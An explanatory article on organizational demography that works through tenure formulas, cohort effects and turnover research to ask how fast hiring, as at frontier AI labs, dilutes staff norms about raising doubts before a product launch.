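# Organizational demography and how newcomer cohorts shift a firm's norms

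## Tenure, cohorts and norms: the basic ideas

Organizational demography is the study of how the make-up of a workforce affects an organization. Researchers relate the mix of ages, backgrounds and, above all, lengths of service to outcomes such as who quits, who talks to whom and which habits last. An important practical question for firms that hire fast is who teaches whom how things are done when most of the staff arrived within the past year.

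In a slow-growing firm, the few newcomers learn its norms by asking, watching and copying the many colleagues who know the place. But in a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 60 of whom joined within the past year, a recruit who asks a random colleague will probably be asking someone who is also new.

The question of how newcomers shift a firm's norms applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they have grown very fast and have recruited from large technology and finance companies, where people learn other habits. Written procedure and colleagues' expectations both affect whether someone at such a lab will delay a release over a half-formed doubt, and fast hiring could change those expectations.

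### Tenure and cohorts

Tenure is how long a person has worked at the organization. A newcomer has less than one year of tenure and a veteran has a year or more, though some studies use a different cutoff. The tenure distribution is the share of staff at each length of service. Some employers track it routinely. For example, the Victorian Public Sector Commission in Australia lists length of service among its workforce indicators because it shows the balance between renewal, stability and retained knowledge.

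Average tenure is a poor substitute for the distribution of tenure, because very different workforces can have the same average. Two more imaginary firms each have a hundred employees and an average tenure of three years. At one, everyone has been there for three years. At the other, eighty people arrived six months ago and twenty have been there for thirteen years. The first firm has no newcomers, while the second has four for every veteran and nobody in between who can still remember being new.

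A cohort is a group of people who went through the same event at about the same time. For demographers the event is usually birth, but Carter, in *Cohorts*, also gives marriage, migration and graduation as examples. In an organization, the event is joining. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, calls the replacement of one generation by the next "demographic metabolism". Society persists although its members die, and each new cohort may threaten stability but also provides an opportunity for change.

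The comparison with firms is limited. The United States had about 26 births per 1,000 people a year in the 1920s (Lawrence and Tolbert 2007, *Organizational Demography and Individual Careers*), so each birth cohort was small next to the population that raised it, and it had years to learn before it had much influence. A firm can hire more people in a year than it employed at the start, and these recruits are adults who bring habits from earlier jobs and start work almost immediately.

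Cohort and tenure are easy to confuse because, at any given time, earlier cohorts have also served longer. The difference shows only over time, because tenure grows while the year someone joined stays fixed. Suppose this year's recruits raise fewer doubts than their longer-serving colleagues. If they catch up after a few years, they raised fewer doubts only because they were new. If they still raise fewer doubts than earlier recruits did at the same tenure, and nothing else in the firm's present circumstances explains it, the difference comes from when they joined and is called a cohort effect.

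### Pfeffer's proposal

Jeffrey Pfeffer, an organizational theorist at Stanford, set out the field's program in 1983. He proposed that the distribution of attributes across a workforce is a property of the organization, like its size, and has effects beyond those of each person's own attributes. *Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) lists the attributes he had in mind as age, tenure, sex, race, socioeconomic background and religion. He expected their distribution to influence communication, job transfers, promotions and turnover, among other things.

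*Introduction to the Demography Volume* (Bacharach and Tolbert, 1992) reports that researchers had long studied how workers' own characteristics relate to their attitudes and behavior, but before the 1970s had virtually ignored the make-up of the group around them. Pfeffer and two co-authors, quoted in *Organizational Demography* (Ojha, 2000), argued that group dynamics depend on "the proportion or composition of the organizational unit" rather than on a person's sex or race as such. The same reasoning applies to length of service. Someone six months into a job, on a team where everyone else has been there ten years, has plenty of people to copy and will be told when she gets something wrong. If everyone on the team has been there only six months, she has far fewer people to copy and gets much less correction.

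Pfeffer's claim that composition has effects "of its own" requires that the same newcomer become more or less likely to quit because of who else is there. A link between the tenure distribution and turnover is not enough to show this. Suppose newcomers quit at 20% a year and veterans at 10%, whoever their colleagues are. A firm with 80% newcomers will then lose 18% of its staff in a year, and a firm with 20% newcomers will lose 12%, although nobody in either firm has influenced anybody. In *The Use and Misuse of the Coefficient of Variation*, Sørensen passes on a related warning from the organizational researchers Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison that adding up individuals whose chance of leaving falls as they serve longer can produce a spurious link between uneven tenure and turnover. The same mistake is possible with norms. If people speak up less while they are new, a firm full of newcomers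 will be quiet without any change in what its members think they ought to do.

Much of the research on the attributes in Pfeffer's list has concerned length of service. Sørensen reports that a 1998 review by Carroll and Harrison covered twenty-one studies of the effects of uneven tenure alone. Pfeffer made tenure central because people who join together form close ties and a shared picture of the firm. They arrive knowing few colleagues and looking for some, so they talk to each other more than to people who came earlier or later. They also go through the same training and the same early crises. Such a group can then act as a bloc, for instance when it disagrees with an older group about how much caution is normal. Tenure also differs from the other attributes because the organization produces it by hiring, keeping and losing people.

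HR Dive describes a study that offers some direct evidence of this bonding. It followed 656 new employees in 32 cohorts at a global information technology services firm. The recruits trained together for several weeks and stayed in touch afterwards. Their bond sometimes worked against the employer, because one member's unhappiness could spread through the cohort and lead others to leave too. Joint training probably explains a good part of the result. When an employer hires people one at a time and places each of them in an established team, they have much less shared experience to bond over.

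Psychologists have more than one explanation for why similar people stick together, and the explanations differ on whether those people need to meet. Similarity-attraction theory holds that people like those who resemble them, so they seek each other out and the group becomes more cohesive. Self-categorization theory, which Ojha traces in this field to Anne Tsui and colleagues, holds that people sort themselves and others into categories and can identify with a group without interacting with its members. Self-categorization may well matter more in a firm of thousands, where two employees who have never met can both think of themselves as having joined before the big expansion.

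Pfeffer also argued, according to Beckman and Burton in *Bringing organizational demography back in*, that composition may predict outcomes better than the intervening factors that are supposed to carry its effects, such as cohesion or shared belief. That would let researchers skip those factors. Lawrence (1997), in *The Black Box of Organizational Demography*, objected that researchers needed to find out how composition comes to matter. Beckman and Burton would rather set the intervening factors aside again, because they think the study of attitudes inside teams has drawn attention away from history and structure.

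Lawrence's argument seems stronger for norms. A researcher can count departures without knowing why anyone left, but a norm consists of what people expect of each other, which is inside the box. Beckman and Burton also rightly note that only a quarter of the 60 articles on top management teams in one review followed their subjects over time. A study of a single point in time can show that firms with many newcomers differ from firms with few, but it can't show a norm changing as the newcomers arrive.

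### Norms, written rules and what leaders say

An informal norm is an unwritten rule of conduct that members expect each other to follow and that they enforce by approval or disapproval. For example, an engineer might see a test result that looks slightly off the evening before a product launch. The result may well mean nothing, and an informal norm can influence whether she stops the launch to report it.

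An employee with doubts about a launch will think about how the people in the room might react, even if there is a handbook rule that everyone should raise concerns and the chief executive repeated it on stage last month. They may thank her and accept the delay, or they may go quiet and remember her as difficult. The norm consists of her expectation of how they will react and their beliefs about what she ought to do. It can change while the handbook and the leaders' annual speech stay the same. Staff may also stop launches over their doubts at a firm that has no written rule about raising them.

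Lawrence and Tolbert define norms more simply, as shared beliefs about what is typical in a given situation. This leaves out the sense that people *ought* to behave in the typical way, and the penalty if they don't. But the definition helps explain how people learn norms, because they infer so much from what they see. Writing about careers, Lawrence and Tolbert argue that employees work out what an organization values by looking at who gets ahead, whatever the official explanation.

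One of their cases is a utility company where Lawrence conducted interviews. Field engineers had long dominated the top jobs. When people from marketing began to get them, employees at first explained the promotions away. They called one "a fluke" and said another had gone to someone so good that her background didn't matter. They saw a pattern only after repeated promotions, and then the norm changed. The launch example is about conduct, not careers, so this case is only an analogy, but the engineer's colleagues presumably do something similar when they notice what happened to the last person who stopped a launch.

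From cases like this, Lawrence and Tolbert propose that norms lag behind changes in composition, and that the lag is longer in large or scattered organizations, where fewer people see any one event. Everyone in a firm of 20 will scrutinize a new colleague, but some people in a firm of 100 may not notice the arrival. Lawrence and Tolbert leave this proposition for others to test. It suggests that an established norm will hold for a while as the staff changes, but the lag could be short in a fast-growing firm if most of the staff are new. The people who dismissed the first marketing promotions as flukes could do so because they remembered the older pattern, whereas a newcomer who sees two such promotions in the first six months has only those two to go on.

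### Four processes

Whether a norm outlasts the people who began it depends on whom the firm hires, how it teaches them, who influences whom, and who leaves. Most of this list comes from Harrison and Carroll, whose *Culture and Demography in Organizations* uses a mathematical model and computer simulations to explore how an organization's culture persists through hiring, socialization and turnover. Standard approaches had concentrated on socialization, but the simulations gave results that no one would have expected from socialization alone. Harrison and Carroll discuss influence among members more fully in a separate article.

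Whom a firm hires affects how much it has to teach newcomers about its norms. A recruit who already believes that a doubt justifies a delay needs to learn little more than whom to call. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the people within a firm become more alike over time, because people apply where they expect to find others like themselves, interviewers favor candidates who resemble them, and those who fit badly tend to leave. Jackson and colleagues tested parts of this argument on 93 top management teams in bank holding companies over four years, and found that reliance on internal recruits predicted a more homogeneous team later. An expanding firm can't rely on internal promotion for long, because each promotion opens a post lower down, and the firm eventually has to hire people whom other employers have trained.

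Organizational socialization is how a newcomer learns the knowledge and conduct expected in a role. Some of it happens in induction courses, but an engineer is more likely to learn about stopping launches by sitting through a few launches next to someone who has stopped one. This takes veterans' time, which becomes scarce when there are many newcomers. The method of teaching matters as well as the amount, and *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) sets out a theory of how the method matters.

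Newcomers learn from veterans, but they also influence veterans and each other. In the model that Carroll and Harrison simulate in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, every member of an organization influences every other to some degree, and the strength of each tie changes with how culturally similar the two people are. If ties strengthen between people who think alike, the members of a large cohort that arrives with its own view of launches will increasingly listen to one another. Rank presumably matters too. Lawrence and Tolbert expect more employees to notice, and to notice sooner, who gets or loses an important post than a minor one, so a single recruit who joins as head of engineering may change a norm more than fifty who join at lower levels.

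Departures can strengthen or weaken a norm. Schneider's argument concerns people who never fitted in, whose departure leaves the remaining staff more in agreement. But when an engineer who stopped a launch four years ago resigns, her colleagues lose their best evidence that they can safely do the same, and later recruits will hear the story only secondhand, if at all. A firm that loses mostly misfits can have the same annual exit rate as one that loses mostly veterans like her, so the rate alone doesn't show how departures affect the norm.

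## How hiring speed sets the share of newcomers

A firm's growth rate and the rate at which people leave it are enough to estimate how many of its staff are new. Boone, van Olffen and colleagues, in *The Genesis of Top Management Team Diversity*, quote Pfeffer's 1997 remark that understanding an organization's demography requires knowing its composition at some starting point and the flows in and out since then. If both flows have been steady for long enough, the starting point hardly matters.

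### The formulas

Let g be the growth rate and q the exit rate, both continuous yearly rates that work like continuously compounded interest. A firm with N employees today had N × exp(−gT) employees T years ago, where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Of those people, a share exp(−qT) still work there. Anyone with at least T years of tenure was on the staff T years ago and hasn't left since, so multiplying the two factors gives the result:

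share of staff with at least T years of tenure = exp(−(g + q)T)

Median tenure, the value of T at which this share is one half, is ln 2/(g + q), or about 0.69 divided by the sum of the two rates.

Only the sum matters, so growth lowers the share of long-serving staff exactly as departures do. Lachanski (2023), in *Point estimation of certain measures in organizational demography using variable-r methods*, reaches the same conclusion from a more general equation. He treats jobs as demographers treat people, with hiring as birth and tenure as age. For example, a firm that doubles every year and loses 10% of its staff has the same tenure distribution as a firm that doesn't grow and loses 55%. The growing firm still has nine in ten of last year's staff, alongside far more new colleagues, whereas most of last year's staff have left the other firm.

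Managers usually know yearly headcounts, not continuous rates. Suppose that over a year the headcount goes from N to G × N, and a share r of the people who were there at the start are still there at the end. The firm then has rN veterans, and the other GN − rN people are newcomers. Dividing by the new headcount gives:

share of newcomers = 1 − r/G

This yearly version holds whether or not growth has been steady. Newcomers (GN − rN) outnumber veterans (rN) when G is above 2r. A firm that keeps everybody has to more than double in a year before newcomers are the majority. A firm that loses 10% of its staff has to grow by more than 80%, and one that loses 20% by more than 60%.

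### A firm that doubles every year

If a firm starts with 100 people, doubles in size every year and loses 10% of its staff a year, after one year it has 90 of its original employees and 110 recruits, so 55% are newcomers. As continuous annual rates, growth (g) is 0.69 and departures (q) are 0.11, which gives a median tenure of about 10 months. After five years the firm has 3,200 people. Many employers would consider it good retention that 59 of the first 100 still work there, but those 59 make up less than 2% of the staff.

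The table compares this firm with three others that also lose 10% of their staff a year, assuming each has grown at a steady pace for a long time.

| Yearly growth | Newcomers | Median tenure | Three years or more | Five years or more | Newcomers per veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.6 years | 73% | 59% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 25% | 2.4 years | 42% | 24% | 0.3 |
| 100% (doubling) | 55% | 10 months | 9% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
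| 300% (doubling every six months) | 78% | 6 months | 1% | under 0.1% | 3.4 |

For comparison, the median employee in the United States had been with their employer for 4.1 years in January 2026, and 20.6% of employees had been with theirs for a year or less, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026). The firm that grows by 20% a year has a somewhat newer workforce than that, and the firm that doubles has a far newer one.

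The last column of the table is G/r − 1, the number of newcomers each veteran must teach if the veterans share the work equally. A ratio of 1.2 can understate the teaching load, because it counts someone who joined thirteen months ago as a teacher, and that person may never have seen a rare event such as a cancelled launch. If people need three years to see enough to teach, the doubling firm has six newcomers for every qualified teacher, ten times the ratio at the firm that grows by 20%.

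Will Larson, who joined Uber when it had almost 1,000 employees and was doubling every six months, estimated how much this teaching reduces output in *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth*. His example has two untrained engineers for every trained one. Each untrained engineer does a third of a trained engineer's work, and the trained one spends half the week teaching, so the three together do the work of 1.16 trained engineers. Interviewing candidates lowers that to 1.06. On-call duty, which only trained engineers can do, lowers it to less than one.

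Two untrained engineers per trained one, which Larson describes as close to a worst case, may be about average for a firm that doubles every six months. He supposes that training takes six to twelve months. With that growth and 10% yearly exits, the tenure formula gives a ratio of two to one if training takes about nine months, and 3.4 to one if it takes a full year. Larson admits that his numbers are rough, and they concern productive work. Learning what colleagues expect of each other could take more or less time than learning the code.

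### When hiring is uneven

The formula for the whole tenure distribution assumes that recruits have arrived at a steady pace for years. Lachanski thinks this assumption is unlikely to hold for long in a labor market, because hiring and exits both vary, and it is at least as doubtful for a single firm.

Suppose a firm has had 100 employees for decades, replacing the ten who leave each year, and then doubles in a single year. At the end of that year, 55% of its staff are newcomers, the same share as at a firm that doubles every year. But 30% have been there for at least five years, compared with under 2% at the firm that keeps doubling. Newcomers can still find someone who remembers how the last crisis went. The share of newcomers alone is therefore a poor guide to how much experience a firm has left, and a second or third year of doubling does damage that the first year doesn't.

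The timing of hires within the year also matters. If the doubling firm hires evenly, about a third of its staff have been there for less than six months and another 22% for between six months and a year. The second group still count as newcomers, but they can answer many of the questions that last week's arrivals ask. If all 110 recruits start on the same Monday, the firm has no such group between the new arrivals and the longer-serving staff.

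If the doubling firm stops growing and only replaces the people who leave, its share of newcomers falls from 55% to 10% within a year and its median tenure rises from 10 months to 21, even though its employees are no more likely to stay. Lachanski warns about the same effect in national statistics, where a drop in hiring raises average tenure even if new jobs last no longer than before. Median tenure in the United States rose from 3.9 years in January 2024 to 4.1 in January 2026, and EconoTimes reports that hiring and quitting rates were both lower in 2025. Some of that rise may therefore come from employers hiring fewer people.

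### When some people leave sooner than others

With a single exit rate q, someone in the second week of a job is as likely to leave as someone in the tenth year. In practice, new jobs are much more likely to end. Lachanski estimates that, at the rates of 2002 to 2004, 68% of new American jobs ended within a year, whereas about two thirds of jobs that had lasted two years went on to reach five. A new hire could expect to stay about 2.5 years, and someone who had completed the first year could expect to stay another 6.4. These estimates cover all nonfarm employment, presumably including a lot of seasonal and temporary work, so a technology firm would probably lose fewer of its recruits in their first year.

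The 2026 figures are also what one would expect if people who survive their first year tend to stay for a long time. If American workers left their jobs at a constant rate, having 20.6% of them in their first year would imply a median tenure of 3.0 years. The actual median is more than a year longer, though past swings in hiring could explain part of the gap.

For a fast-growing firm, this correction changes the share of newcomers only slightly. If people who begin a year as newcomers have a 20% chance of leaving during it, and veterans have a 10% chance, a firm that doubles every year settles at 58% newcomers instead of 55%. Sometimes veterans leave faster. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found that when young high-technology firms changed the model on which they managed their employees, the resulting departures were concentrated among the most senior staff. If the two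 rates in the example are swapped, newcomers still make up 57% of the firm, but the share of staff with five years or more falls from 1.7% to 1.1%, a drop of about a third.

Recruits who leave early also add to the teaching load. Someone who joins in March and leaves in August doesn't appear in a December count, but veterans still had to teach them. If a fifth of recruits leave before the count, the doubling firm has to hire about 138 people to end the year with 110 newcomers. Each of its 90 veterans has then taught an average of 1.5 people instead of 1.2.

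### How an average can hide a team with no veterans

Departments within a firm rarely grow at the same rate. If a firm of 1,000 people loses 10% of its staff during a year but still grows by 20%, a quarter of its staff are newcomers at the end of the year. But if all the growth is in one department, which triples from 100 people to 300, and losses are 10% everywhere, then newcomers make up 70% of that department and 10% of the rest of the firm. The company-wide figure of 25% describes neither group. If that department decides when a product is ready, the company-wide figure greatly understates the share of newcomers among the people making that decision.

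The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with teams. After its first year the doubling firm has 90 veterans and 110 newcomers, enough for 25 teams of eight. If it assigned people to teams at random, fewer than one team in a hundred would have no veteran. But an expanding firm often creates a new team and recruits people to fill it. If this firm put 104 of its newcomers into thirteen new teams, more than half of its teams would have no veterans, while the twelve existing teams would have seven or eight each. The firm would still have 1.2 newcomers per veteran overall, but most newcomers would have no veteran on their team.

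Larson recommends something similar to improve productivity. He would concentrate hiring in one team until it has about eight engineers, then move the hiring to another team, which may be a new one, while the full team settles. This gives each team a calm period in which its recruits become trained. The recruits may still have no one to learn from, depending on who else is on the team. A new team probably needs a few veterans transferred into it before the recruits arrive, but each transfer leaves another team with one fewer teacher. To find out whether its recruits have someone to learn from, a firm would do better to count the teams without a veteran than to calculate another average.

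### Founding, closure and merger elsewhere in the industry

The formulas take growth and exits as given, but a firm doesn't fully control either. Haveman (1995), in *The demographic metabolism of organizations*, argued that a firm's tenure distribution depends partly on what happens to other firms. When companies in an industry open, close or merge, people move between employers, which changes the mix of tenures even at firms that have changed nothing themselves. She expected this turbulence to affect large and old organizations less. In the industry she analyzed, openings, closures and mergers had strong direct effects on managers' turnover. They also had systematic indirect effects on who entered and left management, and on the average and spread of managers' tenure.

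A new firm has no staff beyond its founders, so it has to recruit from outside. Haveman, Broschak and Cohen (2005), in *Good Times, Bad Times*, point out that the obvious candidates are employees of established firms in the same industry, who already know the business, and that recruiters find senior managers more attractive than junior ones. Mergers move much of a workforce at once, and they can also drive out people at the acquiring firm, because some dislike the upheaval or see their chances of promotion disappear.

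In *The ecological dynamics of careers*, Haveman and Cohen (1994) followed top managers at California savings and loan associations, which regulators required to report who held which position. Over half of the managers' moves between firms in the 1970s and 1980s were into newly founded firms or out of failing ones. These managers are a narrow group, and the proportion may well be different for engineers today. But new firms should also draw people from existing ones in other industries where experienced people are scarce.

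A new rival lowers r in the formula. If the rival hires away an extra ten of the doubling firm's original 100 employees, the firm keeps 80 and must recruit 120 to reach its target. Newcomers rise from 55% to 60% of the staff, and each veteran has 1.5 of them to teach. The real loss is probably greater, because the rival will have tried to hire the ten who knew most.

Mergers also make it harder to define a newcomer. When a firm buys a competitor of its own size, its staff immediately doubles, and half of its employees are new by date of joining. But many of the new employees have worked together for years and arrive with their own norms.

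## What gaps between cohorts do to turnover and cohesion

A firm that hires in bursts ends up with cohorts that joined years apart and few people in between. Organizational demographers have mostly asked whether such gaps make people leave. People from different cohorts tend to have less in common and to talk to each other less, so a team divided by such a gap should be less cohesive, and its members should have less reason to stay. They may also quarrel more, which makes some want to leave and gives others a reason to push them out.

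Researchers usually call this cohesion "social integration." David Harrison and colleagues (1998) define it in *Beyond Relational Demography* as the degree to which group members are "psychologically linked or attracted toward interacting with one another" as they pursue a common aim.

A divided team may lose only the people who stand apart, such as a single recruit among seven veterans. Or the division may make the team unpleasant for everyone, so that veterans who could have taught the recruit leave too.

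### Early tests

Bruce McCain, Charles O'Reilly and Pfeffer (1983) studied university departments, some of which had a dominant cohort or long gaps between cohorts. Sørensen reports that they found higher individual turnover where the gaps were larger.

The next year, Wagner, Pfeffer and O'Reilly published a study of 599 top managers at 31 Fortune 500 companies between 1976 and 1980. They measured how far apart the managers in each group were in age and date of entry. Groups in which these distances were more uneven lost a larger proportion of their members, as did groups at firms with poor financial results. Individual managers were more likely to leave if they were older or if they differed in age from the rest of their group. Wagner and his co-authors report no such result for managers who had joined at an unusual time, so their evidence on tenure applies only to groups.

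Neither result shows that cohesion was related to the departures. O'Reilly, Caldwell and Barnett (1989), in *Work Group Demography, Social Integration, and Turnover*, measured cohesion using 79 respondents in 20 work units of a convenience-store chain. Units with more uneven tenure were less cohesive, and people were more likely to leave the less cohesive units. The results were significant only for the cohesion of the unit as a whole, not for each person's own sense of belonging. Yet the people who left tended to be the more distant members. The simplest reading is that uneven tenure weakens the whole group and its more distant members leave first. With about four respondents per unit, though, a few resignations could have changed the results.

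A larger study by Jackson and colleagues, of 93 bank management teams, found less support for a link between uneven tenure and turnover. About a third of the 625 executives on those teams in 1985 had left by 1988. Differences within teams on seven attributes together accounted for 22% of the variation in turnover between teams. Uneven tenure contributed almost nothing to this, and its correlation with turnover was 0.02. Differences in age and in whether executives had worked outside the financial industry mattered most.

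Jackson and colleagues also found that executives who differed from their teammates in education level, field of study or outside experience were more likely to leave, but those with unusual tenure were not. The team's overall mix still predicted whether a member would leave after the researchers controlled for how much that member differed from the others. This suggests that a mixed team can also lose people who fit in well. However, the effect was small and came from all seven attributes together, so it is weak evidence about tenure.

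The researchers suggest that uneven tenure may matter mainly when cohorts have had very different experiences of the organization, such as expansion and decline. The executives they studied had been with their banks for an average of 16 years. At a firm that has grown from 100 people to 3,200 in five years, the first and latest recruits have had very different experiences of it, so the bank study may understate the effect of uneven tenure there.

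Most published studies still found an association between uneven tenure and turnover. Williams and O'Reilly's 1998 review identified nine such studies, and Sørensen counts only one of them, by Wiersema and Bantel, that found no association. Jackson and colleagues' result for tenure would be a second. But most of this research used the same measure, which makes the agreement between studies less reassuring.

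### Why the usual index misleads

Researchers often measure how uneven a team's tenures are with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member's tenure lies from the team's average. Sørensen notes that sixteen of the twenty-one studies of uneven tenure in Carroll and Harrison's review used the coefficient. He objects that it mixes how spread out a team's tenures are with how long its members have served on average.

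| Team | Tenure of each member (years) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| B | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The members of Team B joined exactly as far apart as those of Team A. Team B could be Team A seven years later, with nobody having joined or left. The coefficient would have fallen by more than two thirds, even though the gaps between the four people hadn't changed.

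Fast hiring has the opposite effect because it lowers the mean. In the imaginary firm that doubles in a single year after decades at a constant size, the mean and standard deviation of tenure are both about 9.5 years before the expansion, so the coefficient is 1.0. Afterwards the mean is 5.0 years and the standard deviation is 8.1, so the coefficient rises to 1.6 even though tenure is less spread out.

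If the firm then kept doubling every year, the coefficient would eventually return to 1.0, because under steady growth the mean and standard deviation of tenure both equal one divided by the sum of the growth and exit rates. A firm that doesn't grow would have the same coefficient, even though its standard deviation would be nine and a half years, compared with about 15 months at the doubling firm.

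This would matter less if average tenure had no effect of its own. But demographers expect people to leave more often when average tenure is short. A high coefficient can then predict departures simply because it reflects a low mean. To separate the effects, Sørensen writes the relationship in full, with S for the standard deviation and M for the mean:

turnover = a + b₁(1/M) + b₂S + b₃(S/M)

Most studies included only the last term, S/M. Omitting the other terms is safe only if b₁ and b₂ are both zero, and Sørensen found no one in the field who had given a reason to think they are.

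Researchers who defend the coefficient usually point out that it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, and often cite a paper by Paul Allison on income inequality. This property is useful for incomes, which may be counted in dollars or yen, but researchers can measure everyone's tenure in years. A better defense is that a two-year difference may matter more in a team with an average tenure of five years than in one with an average of twenty. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and Sørensen tested it.

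### Television managers

Sørensen used yearly industry directories to follow 7,638 senior managers at American television stations between 1953 and 1988. The average team had about nine members, with a mean tenure of just under four years. He estimated each manager's chance of leaving, allowing for rank, the station's resources, recent departures from the team and how long the manager had been there.

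With only the coefficient of variation in the model, he got the usual result that managers left more often when it was high. The effect was modest. He estimated that a typical difference between teams in the coefficient changed the rate of departure by about 4%. He then replaced the coefficient with its two parts, the mean and standard deviation of tenure. Each extra year of average tenure lowered the rate of departure by between 5% and 6%, while the standard deviation had no significant effect, so the apparent effect of unevenness had come from the mean.

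His criticism may also help explain the result from the banks. Jackson and colleagues used the same coefficient, but average tenure in their teams was almost unrelated to turnover, so it could contribute little to any correlation between the coefficient and turnover.

Sørensen's result still suggests that colleagues matter, because his model controlled for a manager's own tenure. A manager with a given length of service seems more likely to leave a team of newer people than a team of veterans. The effect seems to come from how new the colleagues are rather than how unevenly they joined. But he grouped managers into broad bands of tenure, the first covering three years, so some of the effect may still come from the managers' own newness. A badly run station will also keep losing people and so always have a new team, and controlling for two years of past departures probably removes only part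 of this bias.

Sørensen tested whether spread in tenure matters less in long-serving teams and found that it matters more. By his estimates, an extra year of standard deviation made almost no difference to departures in a team with a mean tenure of two years, but raised the departure rate by about 5% in a team with a mean of ten years. He had no ready explanation from existing theory, but suggested that a long-serving team with very uneven tenure may have a handful of newcomers among many veterans. He also warned that the pattern might be peculiar to television stations. If it holds elsewhere, gaps between cohorts would harm cohesion least in very new teams and most when a few recruits join a long-serving one.

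### Departures can create the gaps

Turnover can cause uneven tenure as well as result from it, because the people who leave are often the newest and their replacements are newer still. If the member of Team A with one year of tenure leaves and a replacement arrives a year later, the four tenures are then 0, 3, 5 and 6 years, and the standard deviation has risen from 1.6 to 2.3. A manager who drives away the newest recruit every year will produce both high turnover and uneven tenure, even if nobody minds the unevenness.

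Departures may also lead directly to more departures. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016), in *Collective turnover*, combined 159 studies of turnover in whole units and organizations and found evidence that turnover is contagious. They argue that people who see a colleague find a better job realize they could do the same, and that those who stay often have more work and fewer friends. A team where this happens would lose people and have uneven tenure at the same time.

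Following people for longer helps separate cause from effect. In *The Longitudinal Effects of Group Tenure Composition on Turnover* (2000), Sørensen reconstructed television managers' past teams as well as their current ones. Managers who had been in teams of uneven tenure throughout their time at a station were more likely to leave, but the current mix of tenure generally made no difference.

Earlier studies that compared only the current tenure mix with turnover may have been measuring the effect of past years, because a team with uneven tenure today probably had uneven tenure last year. The finding also suggests that the strain builds up slowly. A firm that expands in a rush and then spends two years evening out its teams may still lose people because of the rush. This is only an inference from one group of senior managers, and departure records don't show what about those years made them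 leave.

### The steps in between

Lawrence objected more broadly in 1997 that researchers typically measured a group's make-up and an outcome such as turnover, but only assumed the steps connecting them. She called the result a "black box" of vague and untested theories. When she spelled those theories out, she found that a single demographic explanation could contain several mutually exclusive ones, and that earlier research supported them only weakly.

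Recruits and veterans might leave a divided team because they hardly speak to each other, or because they speak every day and argue. Both explanations predict more departures, but a manager who brings the two groups together will help if they hardly speak and make things worse if they argue.

Lawrence had tested one of these steps, contact between colleagues, with Todd Zenger in 1989. In the research teams they studied, how often teammates discussed technical matters depended on how close they were in age. Similar tenure mattered for conversations with engineers outside the project. If that is typical, a gap between cohorts cuts people off from other teams more than it divides teammates. A recruit might learn from the veteran at the next desk how her own team handles a doubtful test result, but hear about other teams mainly from people who joined when she did.

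More cohesion doesn't always improve communication, either. Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, studied 50 research and development groups. Groups whose members had worked together longer were more cut off from important sources of information inside and outside the organization, and their technical performance was worse. Communication was more closely related to the group's tenure than to that of individual engineers. This is fairly good support for Pfeffer's claim that composition has an effect of its own, though the problem here was too much stability.

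Researchers have treated the idea that gaps lead to conflict more carefully since Lawrence's critique. *Demographic Diversity, Conflict, and Work Group Outcomes*, a 1996 theory paper by Lisa Pelled, had already separated emotional conflict from conflict over the task, and proposed that the balance between them depends on how visible a difference is and how closely it relates to the job. Two engineers may disagree about whether a product is ready and still get on very well, or dislike each other without disagreeing about the product. Pelled, Eisenhardt and Xin (1999), in *Exploring the Black Box*, then studied conflict in work groups and described the connection between diversity and how groups function as a "complex link".

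The last step, from poor relations to departure, has broader support. *Collective turnover* lists shared attitudes and perceptions, along with personnel changes, as the strongest influences on turnover. But those perceptions include fairness and the quality of management as well as cohesion, and none of them has to depend on when people joined. There is much less evidence that a gap in tenure weakens cohesion, which is the step that matters most here. That evidence comes largely from small studies such as the one of 20 convenience-store units.

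### Larger reviews and the question of norms

Later reviews cover far more teams, but most examine how diversity in general relates to team performance. Joshi and Roh, in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams and found that the direct effects of diversity on performance were very small, but doubled or tripled once they accounted for industry, occupation and type of team. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024) combined results from 38,304 teams and found that people in more diverse teams were more likely to sort colleagues into categories. A meta-analysis of team performance by Wallrich and colleagues (2024) treats tenure as one kind of job-related diversity and concentrates on other kinds. Given these reviews, a large general effect of uneven tenure seems unlikely, but they don't show what happens when a firm doubles in size in a year.

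Uneven tenure may even help a group when conditions turn bad. Jia Li and colleagues argue that performance will fall less if the group's tenures become more varied as people join and leave. They expect the benefit to be weaker if the group is also growing, as is usual at a fast-growing firm.

Hardly any of this research measured norms. Lawrence and Tolbert observe that most work in the field has dealt with job satisfaction, commitment, promotions and turnover. One reason is presumably that departures are easier to measure. A researcher can count them decades later from a business directory that lists who held a post each year, but the directory doesn't record what those people expected of one another.

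Departures are a poor substitute for a measure of norms, because a count of them doesn't show whether a firm lost its misfits or the people who upheld its norms. Jackson and colleagues counted resignations and forced exits together because official accounts of executive departures are unreliable. The contagion argument comes closer to norms, because Hancock and colleagues expect repeated departures to change what people believe about leaving. But the studies they combined on this point recorded personnel changes and turnover, not those beliefs.

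Researchers can't infer a team's norms from its cohesion either. Two cohorts may get on well and still disagree about when a doubt justifies a delay, or a close team may agree that nobody should raise doubts. To find out whether cohorts that differ in tenure also differ in norms, a researcher would have to ask members of each how they expect colleagues to react when someone stops a launch. Asking the same people again a few years later would show whether the newer cohort had come to share the older one's expectations.

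## How newcomers are taught a firm's norms

Whether newcomers come to share an older cohort's expectations depends partly on how the firm brings them in. One recruit may spend her first month learning the job in a classroom with thirty others, while another learns it beside the person she will replace. Van Maanen and Schein argued in 1979 that such differences affect whether newcomers carry on a role as they found it or change it.

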